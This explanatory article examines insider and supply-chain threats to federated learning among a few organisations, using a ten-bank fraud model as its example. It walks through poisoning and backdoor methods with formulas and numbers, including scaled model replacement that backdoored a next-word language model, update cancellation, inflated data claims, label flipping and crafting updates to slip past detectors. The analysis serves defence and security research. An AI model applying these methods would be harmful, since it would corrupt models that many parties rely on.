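# Insider Threats and Supply-Chain Compromise in Federated Learning Networks

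## How organisations train a shared model, and whom they have to trust

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016 for models on mobile phones. Banks, hospitals and drug companies have since taken an interest, because confidentiality duties or the law often keep them from sharing records.

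Federated learning keeps each organisation's data hidden from the others, so nobody outside an organisation can check what it trained on, or what its staff and software did to the result before sending it. A dishonest employee at one participant, or a tampered program from a supplier, may therefore be able to alter the model that all the participants rely on.

### One round among ten banks

Suppose ten banks want a model that flags fraudulent payments. Each has seen only some kinds of fraud, and none may share its customers' records with the others. They agree on a coordinator to run the central server. The coordinator might be one of the banks, an industry body or a software company. Each bank is a member of the network (also called a client, participant, site or silo in research papers).

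Training goes in rounds. The coordinator sends every bank the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters, along with the program that trains it. Each bank runs the program on its own transactions, which shifts the parameters towards values that would have caught the bank's frauds. The resulting change in the parameters is the bank's update. The coordinator collects the ten updates and combines them into one change by a fixed rule, a step called aggregation. It then applies that change to the model and sends the new version to all ten banks for the next round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the same sequence, but starts by selecting participants, for networks too large for everyone to take part.

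Trials in finance have followed this pattern. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a trial with 13 financial institutions using ten million artificial transactions. The federated model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, simulated five banks with 200,000 synthetic payments each, about one in 200 of them fraudulent. They measured F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a model misses frauds or raises false alarms. Models that the banks trained alone averaged 0.643, the federated model scored 0.903, and a model trained on all the data in one place scored 0.925.

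Most of that gain came from types of fraud absent from a bank's own training data, on which banks scored above 0.94. This is the reason to join such a network, but it also creates the security problem, because a bank that picks up useful behaviour from data it cannot see could pick up harmful behaviour in the same way. Roth and colleagues assumed that all the banks were honest and did not test any attack. Because the data were synthetic, it is also unclear how well either model would do against real criminals. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

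### Federated averaging

The usual aggregation rule is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced together with the term federated learning. In terms of updates, it reads:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of parameters at the start of round $t$, and $w_{t+1}$ is the list the coordinator sends out afterwards. $K$ is the number of members taking part, and $k$ is any one of them. Member $k$'s update, $\Delta_k$, is its parameters after local training minus $w_t$. Member $k$ trains on $n_k$ examples, and $n$ is the total for all $K$ members, so $n_k/n$ is that member's share of the data. McMahan and colleagues averaged the members' finished models instead of their updates, which gives the same result because the shares add up to one.

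Weighting updates by transaction count can let one bank override the other nine. Suppose nine banks want to raise a parameter by 0.02 and the tenth wants to lower it by 0.10. If all ten hold 200,000 transactions, each has a weight of one tenth and the parameter rises by 0.008. If the tenth bank instead holds a million, its weight is about 0.36 and the parameter falls by about 0.023. This weighting makes statistical sense because more data usually gives a better estimate, but the coordinator never sees the transactions and so cannot count them itself.

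McMahan and colleagues tested model averaging on two small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full set of images than either network alone. Members therefore begin each round from a common model, and whoever supplies that model influences all the training that follows.

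The federated averaging formula does not test whether an update is honest. It is still the most widely used rule for combining updates, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025). *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 software platforms from industry and academia. All 14 offer federated averaging, but only three list any form of robust aggregation, the family of rules designed to limit the effect of a minority of bad updates.

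### Few organisations or many phones

The ten banks form a cross-silo network, in which a few organisations train a shared model. Google's phone keyboard uses a cross-device network, whose members are very large numbers of phones or sensors. The figures below come from Avent and colleagues. The information about legal ties in cross-silo networks comes from interviews discussed after the table.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
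|---|---|---|
| Members | Typically 2 to 100 organisations | A million to ten billion devices |
| Taking part in a round | Usually all of them | 50 to 5,000 devices |
| Taking part over time | Round after round | Probably once per model |
| Identity | The coordinator knows each member by name | The coordinator cannot single out a device |
| Legal ties | Contracts between organisations | A company and the users of its product |

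*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts the usual size of a cross-silo network at dozens or hundreds of members, though the upper limit is loose. Cross-device networks are still far larger, which changes what one bad member can do. Even if the coordinator picks 5,000 devices per round from a population of only a million, a given phone has a one in 200 chance of taking part in any round. A bank in a network of ten takes part in every round, with about a tenth of the total weight, and can adjust its behaviour after seeing each new model. Avent and colleagues accordingly judged that an attacker with one member may be insignificant in a cross-device network but could have an enormous impact in a cross-silo one.

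Networks between enterprises are mostly cross-silo because the records sit with a modest number of organisations that know one another, run servers around the clock and have legal departments. The cross-silo set-up also suits a single company that may not move its data between countries. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people from member organisations, platform companies and research groups. All of them described projects within established relationships under legal contracts, and every deployment had a single trusted coordinator, usually the member that led the consortium. The interviews also show that the field is young. One platform developer had seen few large-scale successes, and several projects had not got past a proof of concept. The best-known systems in daily use are still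 the cross-device ones run by large technology companies, which is one reason to be careful when applying findings about attacks on phones to banks.

### What each party cannot see

The coordinator sees neither a member's data nor the training that produced its update. In the simulation by Roth and colleagues, each bank also reported its training metrics to a central monitoring server, which helps to spot a site that has dropped out or a run that has gone wrong. But those metrics come from the member's own machines, so anyone who controls the machines could report false figures.

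A member sees even less. It receives the new model each round and knows its own update, so at best it can work out the others' combined contribution, not their individual updates. It often cannot see what the server does, so it has to trust that the coordinator combined the updates as agreed. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that the method still requires some trust in the server. Members may prefer this distance from each other. One interviewee at a financial firm told Kuo and colleagues that outside members wanted to talk only to the coordinator.

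Updates can give away data. For example, McMahan and colleagues pointed out that in a simple text model that counts words, the parameters that change reveal exactly which words a user typed. Secure aggregation addresses this with cryptography that lets the coordinator learn the combined update but no single member's. One approach is to hide each update with a mask, which is a secret random number. Suppose two banks agree on 7.31. The first adds it to its update of 0.02 and sends 7.33. The second subtracts it from its update of −0.10 and sends −7.41. Each message looks meaningless alone, but the sum is still −0.08. With ten banks, every pair can share such a number, and all the masks cancel in the total.

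Secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from examining a suspicious update, because the coordinator never sees individual updates. Roth and colleagues recommend it as a remedy for their assumption that all banks are honest. It would help against a prying coordinator, but it does not stop a bank from sending a harmful update, and it removes the most direct way of noticing one. Half of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues compared support secure aggregation.

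### Attacks on the model

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model by tampering with what a member contributes. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, for instance by relabelling fraudulent payments as legitimate, and the member's software, working normally, computes a bad update from it. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly. Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, since bad data affect the shared model only through the update. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly more powerful, though they knew of no formal proof. Poisoning differs from inference, in which an attacker tries to learn about the members' data and may leave the model untouched.

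Some poisoning makes the model worse overall. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose, and its accuracy on everything else stays normal. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels all green cars as birds but handles other pictures correctly. A fraud model with a backdoor could pass every routine test and still fail to flag one kind of fraudulent payment.

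A Byzantine member is one whose updates may be arbitrary, through fault or malice. The term comes from distributed computing, where engineers want a system to keep working however a few of its parts behave, without first finding out the cause. A bank with a broken data pipeline can therefore be Byzantine without any attacker. Chen and colleagues, however, use "Byzantine attack" only for deliberate poisoning that degrades the whole model.

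### An attacker's position and the route to it

Those terms describe what happens to the model. Two others describe how an attacker gets close enough to touch it.

An insider is a person with authorised access at a member, the coordinator or a contractor who misuses that access, is careless with it or has it stolen. In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says the harm can come from malicious, complacent or unintentional acts. Security Magazine counts victims of stolen credentials as a third type, alongside malicious and negligent insiders, and extends the term to vendors, temporary staff and AI agents with delegated privileges. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that arrives through software, a model, data, hardware or a service from a supplier the victim trusts.

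Insider threats and supply-chain compromise are routes into a federated network, as distinct from the position that the attacker ends up holding. There are three such positions. An attacker at a member controls one update per round. An attacker at the coordinator controls the model that everyone receives. An attacker at a supplier controls something that members or the coordinator run or build on. Avent and colleagues also separate route from position when they describe the attacker at a member as someone with full administrative control of its machine, "either by design or by compromising the device".

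If the seventh of the ten banks sends a harmful update, a data scientist there may have taken a bribe, a thief may have logged in with her password, or a software library the bank installed may have altered the training. The coordinator could receive exactly the same numbers in each case. A filter that works on updates has the same chance of catching the attack whichever of the three caused it, whereas vetting staff would not stop a compromised library.

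One route can also give an attacker several positions at once. If all ten banks install the same tampered release, the attacker is inside all ten, which undermines any defence that relies on most members being honest. HL7 Europe's *Threat model and attacks*, written for an EU-funded network of hospitals that study prostate cancer, includes a setting in which at least 80% of the hospitals and the aggregator are honest. With ten hospitals and one aggregator, that allows for two dishonest parties. It also treats the maker of a secure processor as potentially malicious, and suggests combining processors from several makers so that an attack would have to compromise all of them.

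### A map of trust

Few members could build all of this themselves. *Development and Design of FLKit* (2026), on a toolkit for health and life sciences, lists distributed computing, machine learning, privacy mathematics, software packaging and data harmonisation among the skills a project needs, so members buy or borrow what they cannot build. In Roth and colleagues' set-up, administrators used one dashboard to generate signed "startup kits" with each bank's credentials, and the dashboard also sent the training code to every site automatically. The signature on a kit shows who issued it and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that its contents are harmless. The five simulated banks and the server also ran in one company's cloud, on software packages built from a common base. This is convenient for a trial but would give a real network several single points of failure.

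| Members rely on | Who controls it | What a member has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff and contractors at the other members and the coordinator | That none of them misuses, neglects or loses their access |
| Code | Developers of the framework and its libraries, and whoever submits training jobs | That the program does only what its authors describe |
| Data | Each of the other members, and anyone who feeds data to it | That the examples and labels are genuine |
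| Starting model | The coordinator, or an outside publisher | That it has no hidden behaviour before the first round |
| Machines | Cloud providers, chip makers and each party's own administrators | That the hardware runs the agreed software and nothing else |

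## How one member's update can override the others

Suppose the ten banks' fraud model has only one parameter, and every bank's update counts equally in the average. Nine banks train honestly and each sends an update of +1. The tenth wants the parameter to go down by 1, so it sends −19. The ten updates add up to −10, so their average is −1, and the tenth bank gets the change it wanted even though the other nine sent the opposite.

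The tenth bank could produce any other change just as easily. Since the other nine updates total 9, it can bring the average to any number U by sending 10U − 9. For an increase of 5, it sends 41. A real model has millions of parameters, but federated averaging handles each one separately, so the bank can repeat the calculation for all of them and choose the entire model. It needs no more data than the other banks to do this, but the coordinator must accept whatever numbers it receives.

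### Why no choice of weights helps

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every rule of this kind has the same weakness. Take any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$F(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i V_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the update from member $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is that member's weight, which may be any number except zero. The theorem states that a single Byzantine member can make $F$ equal any result $U$ it likes. For the proof, let member $n$ be the Byzantine one and let it send

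$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Bigl(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Bigr)$$

Substituting this update into the rule cancels the honest members' terms and leaves the target, $U$. For example, if ten members each have a weight of one tenth, the nine honest updates are +1 and the target is −1, the malicious member submits −19.

Federated averaging is a weighted sum of this kind, with each member's share of the data as its weight. If the coordinator gives a suspect member less weight, the member can compensate by sending a larger update. For example, if its weight is one hundredth and all the others send +1, it can send −199 to make the result −1. A weight of zero would work, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the coordinator would first have to know which member is Byzantine. The theorem does not apply to rules that are not weighted sums, such as the median, but these have limits of their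 own.

In their proof, Blanchard and colleagues assumed that Byzantine members know everything, including what the others are sending in the current round. Our tenth bank lacks that advantage because it has to send its update before it sees the other nine. A rough guess at their total may be enough, though, because averaging divides the attacker's error by ten. If the bank is aiming for an average of −1 and expects the others to send a total of 9, but they send 8, the average comes out at −1.1. How good the guess has to be depends on what the attacker wants.

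### What the attacker might want

An attacker who wants to degrade the model hardly needs to guess, because almost any sufficiently large update will wreck a plain average. But all ten banks would soon notice that their fraud model had stopped working.

A member may instead want to steer the model towards its own data. A bank that serves mostly small businesses might prefer a model that is excellent on business payments and poor on other customers' payments. This attacker has to remove the other members' influence while keeping its own, which requires knowing fairly well what the others contributed.

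An attacker who plants a backdoor wants to add one narrow behaviour without changing the rest of the model. The honest members' work helps the attacker, because nobody would keep using a model that performed badly.

The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower overall performance or stop training from converging, from targeted attacks, which harm a specific task and spare the rest. Steering does not fit neatly into either class, because the attacker wants good performance on its own data and may not care about performance on other data.

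### Replacing the whole model

In 2018 researchers at Cornell Tech showed how to plant a backdoor without knowing the other updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, called their method model replacement. The attacker trains its own model, $X$, which does the normal job well and also contains the backdoor. Among $K$ members of equal weight, the update that would turn the shared model $w_t$ into exactly $X$ is

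$$K\,(X-w_t)-\sum_{k\neq m}\Delta_k$$

where $m$ is the attacker and the sum covers the updates of all the others. The attacker does not know that sum, but late in training it can leave it out. By then the shared model has learned the patterns that everyone's data have in common. What remains in each honest update mostly reflects quirks of one member's data, and these pull in different directions and largely cancel. The attacker can therefore send just the first part, the difference between its model and the shared one, multiplied by $K$. Averaging divides by $K$ again, and the new shared model is approximately $X$.

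Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, divided among 100 simulated participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with an unusual feature, such as green paint, as birds. In the second, 83,293 Reddit users stood in for phone owners and trained a model that suggests the next word, with 100 of them taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word. The researchers' aggregation rule had a setting for how far the model moves in each round, and with the values they used, the attacker had to multiply its update by 100 in both tasks.

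One attacker in one round was enough to raise backdoor accuracy to almost 100% in the next model. It then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not suffer. Data poisoning without scaling failed under the same conditions. When the attacker controlled several participants and attacked every time the server picked one, controlling 1% of the participants worked as well on the photographs as data poisoning with 20%. In the word task, eight compromised users out of about 80,000 brought average backdoor accuracy to 50%, and data poisoning needed at least fifty times as many to match that.

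As expected, how long a backdoor lasted depended on when it was planted. In a run of 10,000 rounds, later training quickly erased backdoors from the earliest rounds, because the honest updates were still large and mostly agreed with one another. Backdoors planted after round 1,000 tended to last. The backdoor for green cars faded sooner than the one for cars in front of a striped wall, possibly because the honest participants' pictures looked more like green cars. Even a fairly poor backdoor in the word task survived for more than 20 rounds.

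A model can learn a backdoor without getting much worse at its main task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the large capacity of modern networks, together with accuracy tests that measure only the main task. When they planted ten backdoors in the word model at once, each reached at least 90% accuracy, and accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than one percentage point.

These experiments simulated networks of phones, where an attacker has to wait for the server to pick it. In a network of ten banks, every bank takes part in every round, so a malicious one can wait for a late round to attack and repeat the attack when the backdoor fades. If the server uses plain averaging with equal weights, the attacker also needs to multiply its update only by ten. However, it is harder to hide among ten members than among thousands.

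### One malicious member among ten

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested a network much closer to our ten banks. It had ten members, one of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The members trained an image classifier on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training pictures of clothes and shoes. The attacker wanted the classifier to label one particular sandal as a sneaker.

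The attacker ignored what the other members might send. It calculated the change that would make the model mislabel the sandal and multiplied it by ten to offset the averaging. After three rounds, the shared model gave the sandal the wrong label with high confidence but still reached good accuracy on the other pictures. The attack also worked on a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

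The attack depended on multiplying the update. When the attacker put 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal into its own training data but sent the resulting update unscaled, the attack failed completely because the updates from nine members with correctly labelled sandals outweighed it.

An attacker that takes part in every round can guess the other members' next combined update by assuming it will resemble their last one. Accounting for this guess during training helped the attack a little, raising the model's confidence in the wrong label after two rounds from 0.63 to 0.82. Subtracting the guess directly from the finished update made the attack less successful, and the shared model trained less well.

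Bagdasaryan and colleagues criticised this attack because it changes the label of only one picture and its effect disappears unless the attack continues in every round. Having to repeat the attack seriously limits an attacker with one phone, but it matters much less for a bank that takes part in every round anyway. DAIS's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning*, a project page from defence research by IBM, the US Army Research Laboratory and Princeton, applies the work to military coalitions. Like the banks, coalition partners want a shared model for important decisions and are reluctant to pool their data.

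### Cancelling everyone else's contribution

Subtracting the other members' contributions makes more sense for an attacker who wants to steer the model and does not care how well it serves anyone else. *Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) calls members who do this "dictator clients". A dictator client uses only the successive versions of the shared model, which every member receives, and a record of its own updates. It does not need access to the server or to other members' data or individual updates.

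Suppose the parameter in the one-parameter model starts at 0, nine banks send +1 in every round, and the tenth bank computes −1 from its own data. In the first round the tenth bank honestly sends −1. The updates total 8, so the parameter rises by their average, 0.8. When the tenth bank receives the new model, it multiplies the change by ten, subtracts its own −1 and finds that the others sent a total of 9. In the second round it sends −10, which is its honest −1 plus −9 to cancel the others' first-round total. The others send 9 again, so the total is −1 and the parameter falls by 0.1.

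From then on the parameter falls by 0.1 in every round, as it would if only the tenth bank's updates counted. After 50 rounds it stands at −4.1. Honest training would have taken it to 40, and the tenth bank alone would have taken it to −5. The remaining difference of 0.9 is the other banks' contribution from the latest round, which the tenth bank is always one round too late to cancel. In a real network the honest updates would change as the model changed, but Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri derived the same pattern for the general case:

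$$w_{\text{final}}=\hat{w}_m-\eta\sum_{k\neq m} g_k$$

Here $\hat{w}_m$ is the model that the dictator, member $m$, would have produced by training alone. In this version, members send gradients, which show the direction in which their errors grow fastest, and the coordinator subtracts them. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the model moves per round. The sum covers the other members' gradients from the last round only, so the model keeps nothing they contributed before then.

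To test this, Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri simulated five members who trained a shared image classifier. Each member held only two of the ten classes. With MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one member had all the 0s and 1s, the next had all the 2s and 3s, and so on. The figures below are the percentages of each kind of data that the shared model classified correctly.

| | Honest training | On the dictator's own data | On the other members' data |
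|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 66 to 96 | 94 to 100 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 13 to 53 | 65 to 77 | 0 |

The zeros partly reflect how the researchers divided the data. A model that has seen only 0s and 1s will call every digit a 0 or a 1, so it gets all the other digits wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the dictator reduced the shared model to one it could have trained alone. A test on news articles is even weaker evidence, because each of its four members held a single topic and a model can score 100% on one topic by always giving the same answer. Ten banks' data would overlap much more, since all of them see ordinary payments and many see the same frauds. A dictator among them would probably leave a model that still worked fairly well but could no longer detect the types of fraud that only the other banks had seen, and detecting those was the main reason to join.

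Several conditions have to hold for the attack to work as described.

| Condition | How it fares among a few organisations |
|---|---|
| The coordinator adds up updates as they arrive | Realistic where it uses federated averaging with no further checks |
| Every member takes part in every round | Usual; the attack also worked when one or two of the five members dropped out at random in each round |
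| Each member computes one gradient per round | Often false, because members usually train for longer before they report; Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri left this case to later work |
| The dictator knows the learning rate | Not essential, because a member can estimate it after one round |
| The coordinator does not limit the size of updates | A limit stopped a single dictator but worked less well against several acting together |

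The third condition matters most for our banks, which train for many steps before they report. A bank could calculate the others' combined update from two successive models, so the cancellation should still work in principle. But these experiments have not yet shown how well it works when members train this way.

Secure aggregation would not hinder the attack, which never uses anyone's individual update, and would even help by hiding the dictator's own. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri suggest that a member might do this where a network pays its members according to how much they improve the model. That incentive would apply to every member, and the two researchers also analyzed what happens if all of them try to be the dictator. The members all subtract the same honest work several times over, so the model moves backwards and nobody gets anything useful.

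### Claiming more data than one has

A member can also gain influence by overstating how much data it has, because federated averaging weights each update by the amount its sender reports. Suppose ten banks each hold 200,000 transactions, but one reports ten million. Its weight rises from 10% to about 85%. If it sends −1 while the others send +1, the average is about −0.69, even though its update is no larger than theirs.

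Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested this with a single attacker who claimed to have ten million examples. In one task, recognising handwritten digits, only 60,000 real examples were spread over 100 members, so the attacker had more than 99% of the total weight. The attacker kept sending the negative of the current model, and accuracy quickly fell. Accuracy also fell when the server used a weighted median, which normally ignores extreme values. This median is the value with half the total weight on either side, so a member with more than half the weight determines it alone.

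Ignoring the reported dataset sizes prevents this attack but reduces accuracy when members' datasets actually differ in size. Portnoy and colleagues proposed capping the reported sizes. In their tests, a cap combined with a robust aggregation rule withstood attacks by 10% of the members, and without any attack it was about as accurate as using the true sizes.

A member that lies about how much data it holds is harder to spot if it claims a plausible amount. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, a 2021 survey that also proposes an attack, points out that a server may well question an enormous claim. The survey therefore tests members that hold very little data but claim a normal amount. Among 20 simulated members, honest ones had 2,500 images each and attackers had 100, but all received the same weight. With eight attackers, accuracy dropped by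 20% under two robust aggregation rules, compared with 2% to 5% for two more familiar attacks. The experiment never used fewer than four attackers, so it shows little about what one member could do this way.

For the banks, a wildly exaggerated record count is probably less of a worry than a smaller exaggeration. A coordinator that has signed a contract with a bank can find out roughly how many payments the bank handles, so it would notice a fiftyfold exaggeration. It would have more trouble noticing that a bank had reported twice its real number of usable records. Among ten otherwise equal banks, doubling the count would raise that bank's weight from 10% to 18%.

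### Are large updates too conspicuous?

The attacks on plain averaging rely on sending an unusually large update, except for those in which a member overstates how much data it has. A coordinator that inspected the updates would easily notice a −19 among nine updates of +1 and have reason to investigate it.

Many attack papers assume that the coordinator cannot inspect individual updates because secure aggregation hides them. Chen and colleagues object that more than half of the industrial platforms they reviewed do not offer secure aggregation. Their criticism is fair, but it does not make the networks safe, because a coordinator that can inspect updates must still do so, and few of the platforms include a rule that inspects them.

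Bagdasaryan and colleagues also argued that large differences between updates are normal. Members join because their data differ, so a coordinator that rejects every unusual update would discard the information it wanted. This argument is more convincing for thousands of phones than for ten banks, whose usual updates a coordinator could learn to recognize. The experiments offer stronger support. Scaling the malicious update by less than the full factor still gave high backdoor accuracy in the word task and kept the update closer to the shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained attack models to look normal to a particular detector while keeping the backdoor, and these got past several plausible detectors. This method assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works, which an insider might.

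A scaled update can damage the model enough to be detected, but an attacker can train the update to be less conspicuous. In Bhagoji and colleagues' simplest attack, the coordinator could detect the malicious update by applying it on its own and testing the result, which was far less accurate than the shared model. Simple statistics also distinguished the update from the others. They then had the attacker also train for ordinary accuracy and for similarity to the other members' previous updates. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the malicious update passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds, and a further refinement kept it close to the honest updates throughout.

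The two research groups disagreed about how much damage scaling up a whole update does. Bhagoji and colleagues reported that it does not work before the model has settled, and that scaling up the result of data poisoning hurt the shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy. Timing and the attacker's training method may explain much of the difference, since Bagdasaryan's attacker started from a nearly finished model, changed it as little as possible and kept training it on the main task. An attacker who acts earlier or trains less carefully is more likely to do visible harm.

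### Staying at normal size for many rounds

A bank whose updates are no larger than the others' cannot reverse a change they all agree on. If nine banks send +1 and it sends −1, the parameter still rises by 0.8. But when the other banks' data give little reason to change a parameter in either direction, they send values close to zero, and a −1 from the tenth bank lowers it by about 0.1. After ten such rounds, the parameter has moved about as far as a single update of −10 would have moved it.

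Narrow behaviours suit a patient attacker because few other members' updates affect them. In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94% of the parameters represented individual words, and participants changed only those for words that appeared in their own posts. A backdoor that depended on a rare sentence therefore stayed largely undisturbed. Similarly, if only one bank handles a certain kind of payment, the other banks rely on it to train the model on those payments, and none of them has examples that would correct an error it introduced.

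Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a patient attacker can succeed with normal-sized updates. Unscaled data poisoning was slow and faded quickly in the tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, and the 1,000 mislabelled sandal images had no effect. Both results, however, depended on how often the attacker took part and on whether the honest members had similar data. Bhagoji and colleagues also found that when the server took the median of the updates instead of the average, an attacker that did no scaling still made the model give the wrong label with a confidence of nearly 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds.

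In theory, small, persistent changes can also do lasting harm. Honest updates are noisy because each comes from a limited sample of data. If they range from −2 to +4, a −1 does not stand out in any one round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that attackers can exploit this noise against any aggregation rule that keeps no record of who sent what in earlier rounds. The attackers' small changes add up, and the model never reaches the best solution, however long training continues. The proof requires at least four Byzantine members, and more as the number of rounds grows, so it does not apply to one bad bank in ten. It would become relevant if a tampered program reached several banks at once.

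The same paper explains how to detect such an attacker. Over many rounds, the noise in an honest member's updates averages out, while a steady push in one direction does not. A bank whose updates average −1 over 50 rounds, when everyone else's average +1, stands out even if no single update did. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore have each member send a running average of its updates, and they combine these averages with a robust aggregation rule. Ten banks with fixed identities are easy to track this way, provided the coordinator can see which bank sent which update.

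## From poisoned data to wrong decisions at every member

A bank can also poison the shared model while following every step of the agreed procedure, by running the official training program on falsely labelled records. Researchers call this kind of data poisoning label flipping. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* that a label flipper needs no knowledge of the model or of the other members' data and does not have to tamper with any software. The resulting update can also be ordinary in size, according to *AntiFLipper* (2025), so a limit on the size of updates may let it through.

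### Why the other banks' examples matter

False labels at one bank compete with correct labels at the others. Each bank's training reduces the average error on its own examples. Combined with federated averaging's weighting by dataset size, this gives every example in the network the same weight:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in D_k}\ell_i(w)\right)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell_i(w)$$

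Here $D_k$ is bank $k$'s data and $\ell_i(w)$ is the error of the model $w$ on example $i$. The right-hand side is the average error over all the banks' examples. Federated averaging reduces this average directly when each bank takes one training step per round, and approximately when banks take more. A false label therefore counts about as much at a small bank as at a large one.

Suppose the ten banks have recorded 1,000 cases of one type of fraud, so alike that the model cannot tell them apart. If $a$ of them are labeled "fraud" and $b$ are labeled "legitimate", the model must give them all the same fraud probability, $p$. With the usual measure of error, their total error is $-a\log p-b\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=a/(a+b)$, so the model learns the share of labels that are correct. The table shows what happens if the tenth bank mislabels every case it has.

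| Cases at the tenth bank, all mislabelled | Cases at the other nine, all correct | Fraud probability the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 90% |
| 600 | 400 | 40% |
| 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

If the banks block every payment that scores above 50%, the tenth bank cannot hide the fraud with 100 cases but can with 600. A network that reviewed every payment above 20% would still catch the fraud in the second row, but not in the third. The last row is a worst case, since a real model might still recognise the fraud by its similarity to other types.

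Real examples also differ from one another, so a small minority of false labels can do some harm. Tolpegin and colleagues divided photographs evenly among 50 simulated members, five of which took part in each round, and had the malicious members relabel dogs as cats. With 2% of the members malicious, the model recognised as many dogs as it did with none. With 10%, the share of dogs it recognised fell by about 8 percentage points, and with 40% it recognised no dogs. The first dogs it stopped recognising were probably those it had already come close to classifying as cats.

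### Five malicious members with less effect than three

Counting the malicious members can be misleading when they hold different data. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) simulated ten members for a summer school. The members trained a model to recognise ten kinds of sketch from an online drawing game. The model was already 97.5% accurate when they received it, and they adjusted only its last layer. Some members had only 20 sketches of a given kind. The malicious members relabelled all their circles as donuts.

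| Malicious members | Their share of all training data | Share of circles relabelled | Circles the model called donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| One | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| Three | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| Five | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| All ten | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

The five malicious members had half of all the data but only a fifth of the circles, and their attack had no effect. The group of three had most of the circles and did some damage. This fits the counting argument, though it would lead us to expect more than 12.6% once most of the labels were false. The result may have been lower because the members' sketches were chosen to be hard for the starting model, while the test used ordinary circles, most of which the model had seen in its original training. The attack was also still slowly gaining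 when training stopped after 50 rounds.

Each setting ran only once. The lone attacker had just 31 circles, so the experiment did not test a single member that holds most of a class. For the summer school session where students tried the attack themselves, Perifanis and Pavlidis expected a single poisoner to have little effect while others contributed correct drawings of the same class. They expected coordinated relabelling of most of a class to flip it within a few rounds. They based these predictions on the simulation and published no measurements from the session.

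Honest members counteract a backdoor less than they counteract label flipping. In the same simulation, malicious members also trained the model to label any sketch with a certain mark a donut. The honest members had no marked sketches, so they had no correct labels to counter the false ones. With three malicious members, who altered 6.8% of all the training sketches, the backdoor worked on 22% of marked test sketches. With five, who altered 10%, it worked on 31%, although the same five had achieved nothing by flipping labels. Overall accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point.

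### Rare cases and specialised members

An attacker can get a similar advantage without any mark by choosing inputs that hardly anyone else has. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, call these edge cases. Formally, an edge case is a labelled example whose input has a probability of at most $p$, for some small $p > 0$. One set of edge cases consisted of photographs of one airline's planes, which the attacker labelled as trucks. A normal model would easily recognise these planes, but few members have pictures of them that would correct the false label.

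Wang and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind in models for images, handwriting and text, with 0.5% to 1% of members malicious. Some attacks used only altered data. Honest updates do little to dilute the effect of poisoned data when the honest members have no relevant examples, although earlier researchers had concluded that such dilution makes data poisoning fail in federated learning. *RoFL* (2021) likewise reports that a limit on the size of updates did not stop an attacker who targeted rare inputs and took part continuously, as a bank in a cross-silo network would.

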